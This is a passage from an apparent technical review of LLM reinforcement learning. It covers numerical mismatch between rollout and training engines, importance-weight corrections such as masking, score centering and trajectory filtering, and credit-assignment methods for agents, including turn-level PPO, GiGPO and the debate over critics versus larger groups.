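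Jiang's comparison seems to point the other way, since removing the mismatch did not meaningfully increase reward. But the comparison lasted only 50 steps, and ByteDance's mixture-of-experts run with vLLM was still improving long after that. The Fireworks run, which had a large divergence, failed much sooner, so how long a model can train before a mismatch hurts it probably depends on the size of the mismatch.

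### A smaller learning rate

*Beyond Precision* (February 2026) treats the mismatch as part of an optimization problem. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, validation accuracy collapsed at around update 300, just as the mismatch began to grow quickly. The gradient was also getting larger. Its useful part should shrink as a model fits its training data, so they concluded that noise made up a growing share of the gradient.

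They then cut the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 without changing either engine, and the mismatch stayed small. This suggests that the mismatch depends on the size of the updates as well as on the engines. They hypothesize that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where the model's output is very sensitive to small changes, and that this sensitivity amplifies the rounding errors, but they call the connection an open question.

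Training at the low rate from the start would be slow, so the schedule keeps the original rate until after a warning sign, a surge in response length. At around update 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a short time. The schedule takes the number of updates before the surge, multiplies it by about 1.8, and halves the learning rate each time that many updates pass, until the rate is a tenth of the original. The first cut came at update 204 for the 4-billion-parameter model and at update 160 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Both runs became stable and reached higher peak accuracy than with a constant rate.

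This explanation is compatible with ByteDance's. VeXact prevented the collapse by changing the arithmetic at the same learning rate, and *Beyond Precision* prevented it by lowering the learning rate without changing the arithmetic. Both results would be expected from a feedback loop in which the mismatch distorts the updates, the distorted updates move the weights to a more sensitive region, and the mismatch grows. Either change would interrupt that loop. Lowering the learning rate is much easier, but the gradient remains biased and the model learns more slowly.

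Hugging Face rescued training with a learning rate ten times *higher*, but it was fixing a different failure. At the lower rate its model never started to learn, and larger updates overcame the obstacle. The model in *Beyond Precision* learned well for hundreds of updates before its training collapsed.

### Training the policy to avoid disagreement

*Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) treats the engines as black boxes and trains the policy to reduce the mismatch. For each token, the method subtracts the absolute difference between the two engines' probabilities from the advantage, so the model learns to favor text on which the engines agree. In a case study with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, this penalty prevented the collapse that occurred with ordinary GRPO.

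The penalty also slowed early learning and lowered the final score. Performance improved when Liu and colleagues penalized only differences above a certain threshold, but fell again when they set the threshold too high. They conclude that mismatch within a tolerance region is harmless and that trying to reduce it does more harm than good. Their final method adjusts the penalty's strength automatically, and it improved results on an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

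A penalty reduces the mismatch by changing what the model writes, so the harm from a strict penalty doesn't show that bitwise agreement is unnecessary or harmful. Suppose the engines' log-odds for a token differ by 0.1. If the token's probability is about 0.5, the difference in probability is about 0.025. If it is 0.99, the difference is only about 0.001. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more certain of its next token, which means exploring less. That may be why a strict penalty hurt. Aligned kernels remove the mismatch without requiring the policy to change, and in ByteDance's experiments the run with no mismatch did best.

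Still, the tolerance region matters when deciding whether alignment is worthwhile. If a dense model's engines differ only slightly, bit-for-bit agreement may help very little. Unlike aligned kernels, the method also lets a developer train at high precision while penalizing disagreement with the version users will get, which is less precise and takes less compute to run.

ByteDance, *Beyond Precision*, Liu and colleagues, and Jiang all used mathematics problems in their experiments. ByteDance capped responses at 8,192 tokens for the small models and 20,480 for the large one. Only REINFORCE Zero's run at a lag of 64 tested agentic tool use. Its result is consistent with the earlier collapse of a 14-billion-parameter tool user, which resuming on different processors could prevent. The mathematics results may well understate the problem for agents, whose trajectories are longer and contain unfamiliar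 tool output. But agents also have more ways to fail that are unrelated to the engines' arithmetic.

### What remains when the mismatch is zero

Bitwise agreement between the engines does not reduce policy lag, so any asynchronous system must still correct for it. Per-token importance weights, including REINFORCE Zero's, do not account for changes in which situations the agent reaches. The run at a lag of 64 suggests the resulting bias can be tolerable, at least when the policy changes slowly. Agreement makes lag easier to study, because any remaining difference between the recorded and current probabilities must come from changes in the model's weights.

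Aligning the two engines doesn't address the problem of slow attempts, and it can make them slower. Suppose a two-hour attempt consists of one hour of model generation and one hour of tool use. With IsoExec's 31 percent overhead on generation, the attempt takes about 2 hours and 19 minutes and delays any batch or group waiting for it.

Making the engines agree also does not fix the shortage of informative attempts. A GRPO group in which every attempt fails still gives the model no learning signal.

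It is less clear how much of the damage that researchers attribute to long tasks came from disagreement between the engines. Kim and colleagues shortened Sudoku by letting the model fill several cells in one turn, which probably also reduced the number of tokens over which small probability errors could accumulate. Repeating their experiment with aligned engines would show whether training still collapses at 20 to 30 empty cells.

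## Keeping the policy gradient and correcting its estimate

Many researchers would rather correct for off-policy data than try to eliminate it. Marek and Ryabinin consider aligned engines impractical, and alignment still leaves policy lag, so the gradient estimate has to tolerate some mismatch. Unlike REINFORCE Zero, most of the methods below skip alignment and try to correct for all of the mismatch at once.

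### Capping or dropping a token's weight

The usual per-token correction multiplies each token's gradient by its importance weight $\rho_k$, within some limit. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed for mismatched engines, caps the weight at a constant $C$:

$$\min(\rho_k, C)\, A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k).$$

Masking leaves a token's weight unchanged if it falls within a chosen range and otherwise sets it to zero, so the update ignores that token. Yao and colleagues report that capping improved ordinary 16-bit training and let models trained on 8-bit generations do as well as those trained on 16-bit ones.

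Suppose the model chooses between three tokens, and the engines disagree most about the rarest one. With a limit of 2, the weights are:

| Token | Rollout engine | Training engine | Exact weight | Capped | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The rollout engine samples C one time in a hundred, and the exact weight makes that sample count ten times. The exact weights have a variance of 0.83, which capping or masking reduces to about 0.02.

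Capping or masking the weights biases the gradient. Suppose all three tokens have an advantage of 1, so there is nothing to learn. With exact weights, the average gradient is zero. With no correction, the average gradient for C's logit (the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability) is −0.09. Capping only shrinks this to −0.072, and masking leaves it at −0.09. Training then makes C less likely merely because the rollout engine gave it too low a probability. Marek and Ryabinin object to bounded weights in general because the limit, while reducing variance, brings back part of the bias the weights were meant to remove. If the mismatch is mild, few weights reach the limit and the bias is small.

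*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mask but changes the test for applying it. The paper writes PPO's clip as a mask based on each token's probability ratio, then replaces the ratio with a measure of how much probability has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, its ratio is 2 and PPO may drop it, although hardly any probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, its ratio is 0.83 and PPO keeps it. The new test would treat the second change as far larger.

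*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a divergence budget for the whole response. It gives more weight to divergence at early tokens and, once that divergence has used up the budget, sets a stricter limit on later tokens. The mask never drops a token whose update would bring the two policies closer together.

### Rejecting whole trajectories

A masked token still affects every token after it, because those tokens are conditioned on a choice that the learner might almost never make. PPO's clip also puts no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative. If a change of expert gives a token a probability of 0.001 in the rollout engine and 0.9 in the training engine, the resulting ratio of 900 multiplies the penalty on that token.

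For these reasons, Li, Liu and colleagues accept or reject each trajectory as a whole. Their method, Trust Region Masking, which Li and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares the engines' full next-token distributions at every token. A trajectory counts only if

$$\max_k\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid h_k)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k)\big) \le \delta.$$

The gradient still divides by the original number of trajectories, so rejected ones contribute zero.

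The method comes with tighter versions of the classical error bound, which grows with the square of length. The classical bound assumes that the shift in contexts grows in proportion to the number of earlier tokens. KL divergence does grow this way, but the shift is measured in total variation, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. After $k-1$ tokens the shift is therefore at most $\sqrt{(k-1)\delta/2}$, and summing over $n$ tokens limits the error to about $\tfrac{4}{3} n^{3/2}\delta$. For 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, this bound is 35, compared with 1,677 for the classical one.

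If the KL divergence of the whole sequence, $D$, is also known, the limit becomes $2n\sqrt{\delta D}$, which is 8.2 when $D$ is 0.01. This value of $D$ is very optimistic because it allows an average divergence of 0.0000024 per token, about 200 times less than the smallest divergence in the tool-use experiments of Liu and colleagues.

The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below $\delta$ in every context that the model could reach, in which case the filter has nothing to reject. Once the filter rejects a trajectory, the guarantee no longer applies, as Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore use the acceptance rate as a diagnostic and recommend keeping it above 70 percent. They also prove a weaker guarantee that subtracts the rejection rate from the predicted gain. If the filter rejects 30 percent of trajectories, the predicted gain must exceed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1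 to ensure any improvement, which is far more than a single update normally achieves.

In practice, the filter stabilized training of an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. PPO's clipping made the mismatch worse than unclipped per-token weights did. Limiting either the largest divergence to 0.05 or the average divergence to 0.001 kept the mismatch bounded while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose. Training failed when either limit was doubled and used alone, but worked when both doubled limits were used together. The theory explains little of this success, because the bound rises from 8.2 to 183 with a $\delta$ of 0.05.

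The main drawback for agents is that longer trajectories have more chances to break the rule. If each token breaks it independently with probability $p$, an $n$-token trajectory passes the filter with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.0001$, the filter accepts 90 percent of 1,000-token trajectories, 37 percent of 10,000-token ones and about one in 22,000 of those with 100,000 tokens. The agent would then learn mostly from its shortest attempts, and the attempts that took the most computing time would be wasted.

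The attempts that remain may also be unrepresentative. In Bai and colleagues' website experiments, failed attempts took more than twice as many turns as successful ones, so a filter like this would have discarded more failures than successes, weakening the penalty on mistakes. On tasks that need a long investigation, it would discard the successful attempts.

Li, Liu and colleagues propose variants that use an average instead of a maximum. One variant accepts a trajectory if the mean of $|\rho_k - 1|$ is below a limit between 0.03 and 0.10. Acceptance then depends much less on length, but trajectories with isolated large errors can still be accepted. In a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, a single token with a ratio of 100 raises the mean by only about 0.01.

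### Centering the score

Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, needs neither importance weights nor masks. They wanted to explain why supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model, yet reinforcement learning can collapse when two copies of the same model differ slightly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, with a deliberate mismatch between the two copies. When the rollout engine kept its initial weights, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training. When it received new weights after every update, those rewards gave the least stable training, and rewards centered within each group gave the most stable.

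Their explanation concerns the score, which is the gradient of a token's log-probability. Write $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h)$ for the score of token $v$ in context $h$, and $\bar s = \sum_v \mu(v \mid h)\, s_v$ for the average score under the rollout engine's probabilities. With on-policy data $\bar s$ is zero. With a mismatch it generally isn't, and the average update at that point splits into two parts:

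$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A,\, s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The signal depends on which tokens led to better outcomes. The drift pulls the learner toward the rollout engine's distribution when the average advantage is positive. This pull is harmless in supervised fine-tuning, where the text comes from a fixed source that the model can eventually match. In reinforcement learning, the rollout engine loads the learner's new weights and distorts them again, so the target distribution keeps changing and the error accumulates.

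Score centering replaces $s_y$ with $s_y - \bar s$ for each sampled token $y$. This quantity averages to $\bar s - \bar s = 0$ under $\mu$, so the drift disappears and only the signal remains. A perfect critic would also remove the drift, by making the average advantage zero at every point, but score centering doesn't need one.

*Sampler Replay* (2026) proves that the full version of the method is equivalent to computing the gradient with the rollout engine's logits. The reason is easiest to see with the learner's probabilities written as a vector $\pi$ and the rollout engine's as $\mu$. Let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. The ordinary gradient with respect to the logits is $e_y - \pi$, and centering turns it into

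$$(e_y - \pi) - \sum_v \mu_v (e_v - \pi) = e_y - \mu.$$

In the three-token example, sampling C now gives its logit a gradient of 0.99, and sampling anything else gives it −0.01. C comes up once in a hundred samples, so the average gradient is exactly zero.

Centering still doesn't make the data on-policy, because the signal uses the rollout engine's probabilities. If only C earns a reward, the on-policy gradient for its logit would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With centering it is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, so the model learns to favor C about nine times more slowly.

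Storing the rollout engine's full distribution for every token is impractical, since 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens and use the learner's rescaled probabilities for the rest. This matched the full version in all their tests, and training time stayed within 1 percent of the usual.

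They tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using mathematics problems and progressively coarser number formats for generation. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent accuracy on the training problems. When they also cached the computations for earlier text in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 updates and masking failed later, while score centering reached 52 percent and truncated importance sampling reached 51. In the harshest setting, with 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30 percent, truncated importance sampling 12, and every other method less than 5.

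The advantage is therefore large only when the mismatch is extreme. Marek and Ryabinin chose extreme settings to stand in for long runs with a milder mismatch, because the best methods were indistinguishable in short runs at mild levels. In tests on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with noise added to the rollout engine's weights, training collapsed sooner as the noise increased. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed after about 180 updates at the middle level and 40 at the highest. These results fit the idea that drift accumulates, but nobody has shown that a mild mismatch over thousands of updates behaves like a severe one over hundreds.

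### When the weights are out of date

Policy lag changes the ranking of the methods. Marek and Ryabinin tested this only on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with a rollout engine that received new model weights every 64 updates. Score centering alone did worse than score centering combined with capped or masked importance weights. The capped version caps each importance weight and then subtracts the average of the weighted scores.

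Li, Zhou and Lan found the same pattern on number puzzles, with a rollout engine that kept its initial weights throughout training. For comparison, the 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 8.2 percent of the test puzzles before training and 46.5 percent after on-policy training.

| Accuracy after training | 8-bit generation | Stale weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
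| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Every method lost a lot of accuracy with stale weights, which fits the paper's argument that the bias from lag reinforces itself while the error from 8-bit generation does not.

PPO kept working with stale weights in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, but its accuracy fell to zero in Li, Zhou and Lan's. The difference probably comes from the denominator of PPO's probability ratio. Li, Zhou and Lan used the learner's probabilities just before each batch of updates, so the ratio didn't include any of the lag that had already built up. Clipping limits the lag when the denominator comes from the weights that generated the text.

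The paper's own method, the discrepancy-lag correction, combines several of these ideas. It uses centering to remove the differences between engines and clips the ratio that comes from lag. When the effective sample size of that ratio falls below half, it loads the learner's current weights into the rollout engine. With stale weights, the method reached 31.7 percent accuracy on the small model, no better than the combination in the table.

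The new method helped more on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where truncated importance sampling drifted from the on-policy result by 152 times the normal difference between two on-policy runs, while the new method stayed within twice that difference. However, part of this success comes from removing the lag. If the weights change an hour into an agent's attempt, that first hour still comes from the old weights. For systems that change weights during generation, Li, Zhou and Lan suggest admitting a response only if its effective sample size is high enough, which would probably reject long attempts more often.

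### Undoing updates that don't carry over

As ByteDance's experiments showed, an improvement in the training engine may not carry over to the rollout engine. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that the rollout engine's policy is the one that matters, because it is the one that users get. If $\mu_j$ and $\pi_j$ are the two engines' policies after update $j$, the improvement from the next update is

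$$J(\mu_{j+1}) - J(\mu_j) = \big[J(\pi_{j+1}) - J(\mu_j)\big] + \big[J(\mu_{j+1}) - J(\pi_{j+1})\big].$$

The method first makes a GRPO update with truncated importance weights, which aims to increase $J(\pi_{j+1}) - J(\mu_j)$. It then loads the updated model weights into the rollout engine and generates answers to a set of validation problems. The training engine recalculates the probability of each answer. If the training engine assigns much more probability to good answers relative to bad ones than the rollout engine does, the gain probably hasn't carried over to the rollout engine, and the system restores the previous model weights.

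For example, a correct answer might have an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If their ratios of training to rollout probability, averaged per token, are 1.02 and 0.98, the estimated gap is −(1.02 − 0.98)/2 = −0.02. The system accepts the update only if the gap is above a small negative tolerance.

Liang and colleagues tested this with 8-bit generation and report average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

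| Method | 4 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Masking | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.7% | 52.2% |
| Capped weights and selective undoing | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The improvements are modest, but only the full method stayed stable to the end of training on both models. On the larger model, capped weights alone reached 65.4 percent. Selective undoing alone prevented collapse but reached only 62.8 percent, because rejecting bad updates doesn't produce better ones.

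In a control experiment, undoing 67.0 percent of updates at random didn't keep training from collapsing. The test based on the gap rejected 53.5 percent and training stayed stable, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making fewer updates. Liang and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee of improvement, since the gap is only an estimate. The method would also be hard to use with slow agents, because every update needs fresh validation attempts. If those took two hours, the system would have to wait two hours before keeping or undoing each update.

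### One weight for a whole prefix or turn

Per-token weights ignore how likely the learner was to reach a given point in the text. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore this factor. At token $k$, the context is everything that came before, so the exact correction is the product of the first $k$ token ratios. This assumes that the advantage describes how the current policy would finish the attempt, but GRPO uses the reward that the older policy obtained.

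The product has the exponential variance problem, so Cai and colleagues take its geometric mean:

$$\tilde\rho_k = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i\Big)^{1/k}.$$

If the logarithms of the ratios are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of this mean shrinks roughly as $\sigma^2/k$. The clipping range also narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, from 0.2 for the first token down to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it.

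They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with eight updates per batch and responses of up to 20,000 tokens, and compared the method with ten others. These are some of the average scores on four mathematics and four programming benchmarks:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| GSPO | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| Qi and colleagues' mask | 39.0% | 53.8% |
| RIPO | 40.5% | 57.2% |
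| Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization | 41.0% | 58.6% |

GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the individual token weights. The new method leads GRPO by a large margin, but it leads RIPO, an earlier method by Cai and several of the same colleagues, by half a point on mathematics. It also did better on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The improvement probably does not come from correcting for the situations the learner reaches. Suppose each of 10,000 ratios is 1.0002. Their product is about 7.4, so the exact correction would make the last token count more than seven times as much. Their geometric mean is 1.0002, which changes almost nothing. The geometric mean is probably useful mainly for deciding which tokens to clip, and Cai and colleagues' tests fit this reading. Without clipping, training collapsed. A fixed clipping range of 0.2 let later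 tokens become unstable, while a fixed range of 0.0003 to 0.0004 slowed learning. Using the exact product made training highly unstable.

SORL applies a similar average to each turn of an agent's attempt. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues developed it after a 7-billion-parameter search agent collapsed during PPO training (*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, 2026). Between updates 250 and 300, the critic's advantage estimates began to vary widely and the share of valid tool calls fell sharply, and then the gradient exploded. Most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search query. Once the model stopped producing these correctly, its searches failed.

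SORL gives every token in a turn the same weight, the geometric mean of their ratios. If one bracket in a 50-token turn has a ratio of 3 and the other tokens have a ratio of 1, the whole turn gets a weight of 1.02. This reduced the explosion in the gradient, but occasional spikes and sharp drops in performance remained. SORL therefore also measures how much clipping has removed from the update and divides the gradient by that amount whenever it exceeds 1. This effectively lowers the learning rate for batches that are far off-policy.

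Among these newer methods, SORL has the most direct evidence on agents. The others were tested on mathematics, programming problems or number puzzles, although SAO's experiments on real software bugs also used masking. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. On two question sets, averaged over three runs, ordinary PPO peaked and then collapsed, while the SORL version kept improving. On one of these sets, GRPO and GSPO also collapsed, but the SORL version of GRPO didn't.

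They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Search-R1, an existing PPO method for search agents, averaged 45.4 percent accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 53.9 percent for PPO with SORL and 55.3 percent for GRPO with SORL. The same model without search or further training scored 48.0 percent when prompted to reason step by step.

The GRPO version, which does not use turn-level weights, had the best result. It keeps ordinary token ratios and only scales down the gradient, so the medical results are better evidence for cautious updates than for matching the weights to turns. Medical questions like these also usually take only a few searches. An agent that repairs software over hundreds of turns would be a much harder test of a weight that ignores every earlier turn.

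## Keeping the policy gradient and giving it denser feedback

Even a fully on-policy gradient can treat good actions and mistakes the same way, because one final reward is the only feedback on hundreds of decisions. The papers below see this as the main fault of policy gradients on long tasks, and most of their methods keep the policy gradient but change the advantages it uses.

*From Outcomes to Actions* traces part of the instability to the baseline. GRPO keeps using the average reward from the start of the task, although an agent's chances can change abruptly later on, for example when a search finds the right document or misses it. If $b^*$ is the best baseline in a given state and $g$ is the gradient of the sampled action's log-probability, then using another baseline $b$ adds exactly

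$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2\,(b - b^*)^2$$

to the variance of the gradient in that state.

An agent might start with an even chance of success, then make a bad search that cuts it to 10 percent. If its next action makes no difference to the outcome, GRPO's baseline of 0.5 gives that action advantages with a mean square of 0.25. The correct baseline of 0.1 gives 0.09, and no baseline gives 0.10, so GRPO's baseline is worse than none in this case. In an experiment with search agents, the gap between the starting baseline and the value of later states tended to widen as the turn limit rose.

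### How a critic gives credit to single turns

PPO's critic supplies a baseline that changes along the trajectory. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) converts its predictions, written $V(s_t)$ for the state $s_t$, into advantages. First, GAE computes how much each step changed the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is any reward at that step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Then it adds the later changes with shrinking weights:

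$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on the critic. Here is a successful attempt at fixing a bug, with $\gamma = 1$:

| Turn | Predicted success before | Predicted success after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.30 | +0.34 | +0.70 |
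| Makes a wrong edit | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.40 |
| Repairs the edit | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.60 |
| Submits, and the tests pass | 0.9 | reward of 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the wrong edit gets a negative advantage even though the attempt succeeded. This advantage depends entirely on the critic, so a critic that misestimated the edit's effect would bias the gradient. With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel, and each turn's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that turn. The critic then adds no bias, but the wrong edit gets a positive advantage in this attempt, and only an average over many attempts would reveal its harm.

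Most systems apply GAE to tokens, where even a $\lambda$ of 0.95 reduces the weight of an outcome 1,000 tokens away to practically nothing. Applying it to turns instead, with the same $\lambda$, leaves an outcome 20 turns away with 36 percent of its weight. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore treat each turn as a single action in *Turn-PPO*. The critic makes one prediction after each observation, and every token in the model's response gets the same advantage. They argue that this also makes the critic easier to train, because a token-level critic has to handle a context that usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole page of tool output.

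They compared the methods on WebShop and Sokoban. The scores are average rewards, on a different scale for each environment:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 3 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion, without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion, with long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
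| Sokoban, 7 billion | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The critic helped mainly by keeping training from crashing. Counting by turns helped a good deal in Sokoban but hardly at all in WebShop. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, turning off long reasoning made more difference than any choice of algorithm. On WebShop with long reasoning, the researchers tried to stop GRPO from crashing by removing the division by the standard deviation, dropping the penalty for drift from the reference model, and using more prompts with fewer attempts at each. Only the last change helped, and it only delayed the crash.

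PPO also needed careful tuning. The critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times higher than the policy's, and even slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

GiGPO, the method that Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, gives credit to single turns without a critic. The attempts in a GRPO group all start from the same position, and many of them pass through the same states later, such as the same room or web page. GiGPO collects all the actions taken from each repeated state and compares what followed. It adds this local comparison, $A^S$, to the usual advantage of the whole attempt, $A^E$:

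$$A = A^E + \omega A^S,$$

where the weight $\omega$ was 1 in the experiments.

The example in GiGPO is a page of search results in WebShop. One agent clicks on the wrong item, returns to the page, clicks on the right one and buys it. Another moves on to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO discounts rewards by their distance in turns. If the discount is 0.95 per turn and the purchase comes four turns after the wrong click and two after the right one, the three actions get returns of 0.81, 0.90 and 0. Subtracting their average gives advantages of +0.24 for the wrong click, +0.33 for the right one and −0.57 for moving on. The ranking is correct, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage, and without the discount it would get the same advantage as the right one.

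Feng and colleagues trained models of two sizes with groups of eight attempts. These are the success rates for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

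The comparisons added about half a second to an update that took six minutes. They worked because more than 65 percent of the states in ALFWorld appeared more than once. This was partly because agents early in training kept returning to the same states. If no state recurs, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. This could easily happen in software engineering, where two agents that have edited a file differently are no longer in the same state.

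*From Outcomes to Actions* relaxes the requirement from identical to similar with a method called hindsight policy optimization (HPO). A small encoder model converts each situation and the action taken in it into a point in space, so that two wordings of the same search query land close together. HPO then compares the points from all attempts with the points from successful ones. It looks for a score that is as high as possible on the successful points and as low as possible on the rest, where the scores of two points can't differ by more than the distance between them. (The largest gap such a score can achieve is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets.) HPO then scales each action's score and averages it with GRPO's advantage.

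The constraint keeps the scores from varying wildly but adds some bias. The assumption behind it is reasonable for search queries, but two shell commands can differ by one character and have opposite effects.

On seven question-answering benchmarks that require search, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.1 percent with HPO, 40.5 with PPO and 39.5 with GRPO. GRPO's reward collapsed abruptly during training, while PPO was stable but slow. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, the same model reached 93 percent with HPO, 89 with PPO and 87 with GRPO.

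A second version of HPO takes its successful examples from a fixed collection made before training, so it can learn even from a group in which every attempt fails. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this version scored 39.2 percent on the search questions, compared with 37.5 percent for the first version and 34.7 percent for GRPO. At 7 billion parameters, the two versions of HPO scored about the same.

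### Critics or larger groups?

In July 2026, Pranav Shyam of Google DeepMind and the developer Grad disagreed on X about the value of training critics. Shyam argued that critics are worth training once tool calls create recurring states. Grad trusted them less as the horizon grew and preferred larger groups. Both positions are plausible, since a critic has more examples to learn from when a state recurs, but a longer horizon puts more steps between its prediction and the reward that could correct it.

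In November, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reported the most thorough test, comparing PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It used the same policy objective for both methods and varied the number of attempts per update, the length of the task and how heavily PPO relied on its critic.

Their theory concerns the direction of the gradient. A critic makes the gradient less noisy but can tilt it away from the true one, and a larger batch reduces only the noise. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true gradient, and $\nu$ its noise relative to the size of that average. With $B$ attempts, the expected cosine is approximately

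$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has a $c$ of 0.8 and a $\nu$ of 100, and GRPO has a $c$ of 1 and a $\nu$ of 1,000. With 100 attempts, PPO's gradient has a cosine of 0.57 and GRPO's has a cosine of 0.30. With 10,000 attempts, PPO's cosine is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two cosines are equal at 1,500 attempts.

The experiments followed this pattern, and the critic was more useful in longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 attempts at 25 steps, and 65,536 at 200 steps. In a harder 200-step task with a running robot, a version of PPO that relied lightly on its critic still outperformed GRPO at 65,536 attempts.

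The agents used a 4-billion-parameter language model and worked in a terminal for up to 64 turns. PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, the two methods tied, but GRPO used 18 to 29 percent less computing time.

These results count against Grad's view that critics become less useful as tasks lengthen. They also support part of it, because GRPO caught up in most settings given enough attempts, and relying heavily on the critic distorted the gradient more as training went on. The study doesn't directly test larger groups, because GRPO's groups stayed at 16 in the terminal runs and the larger batches contained more tasks. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld runs are stronger evidence for Grad on that point. Larger groups did much better in those runs, although they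 also meant more attempts in total.

Wei and colleagues gave their critics help that ordinary critics don't get. In the terminal experiments, the critic trained for 250 updates before the policy started to learn, and it had access to the hidden tests and the target state. They also did only one training run per setting. A poorly trained critic can do harm, as it did on the longest Sudoku puzzles in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

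The evidence for Shyam's point about recurring states is weaker. ALFWorld has many such states, yet in Feng and colleagues' experiments PPO scored 18 points below GRPO with the smaller model and only 3 points above it with the larger one. GiGPO outperformed both by comparing the recurring states directly. Recurring states therefore make finer credit assignment possible, but a critic may not be the best way to use them.

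On the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, did almost exactly as well as PPO that relied lightly on the critic. Most of the critic's value on these tasks therefore seems to come from reducing noise, and little from passing credit between steps.

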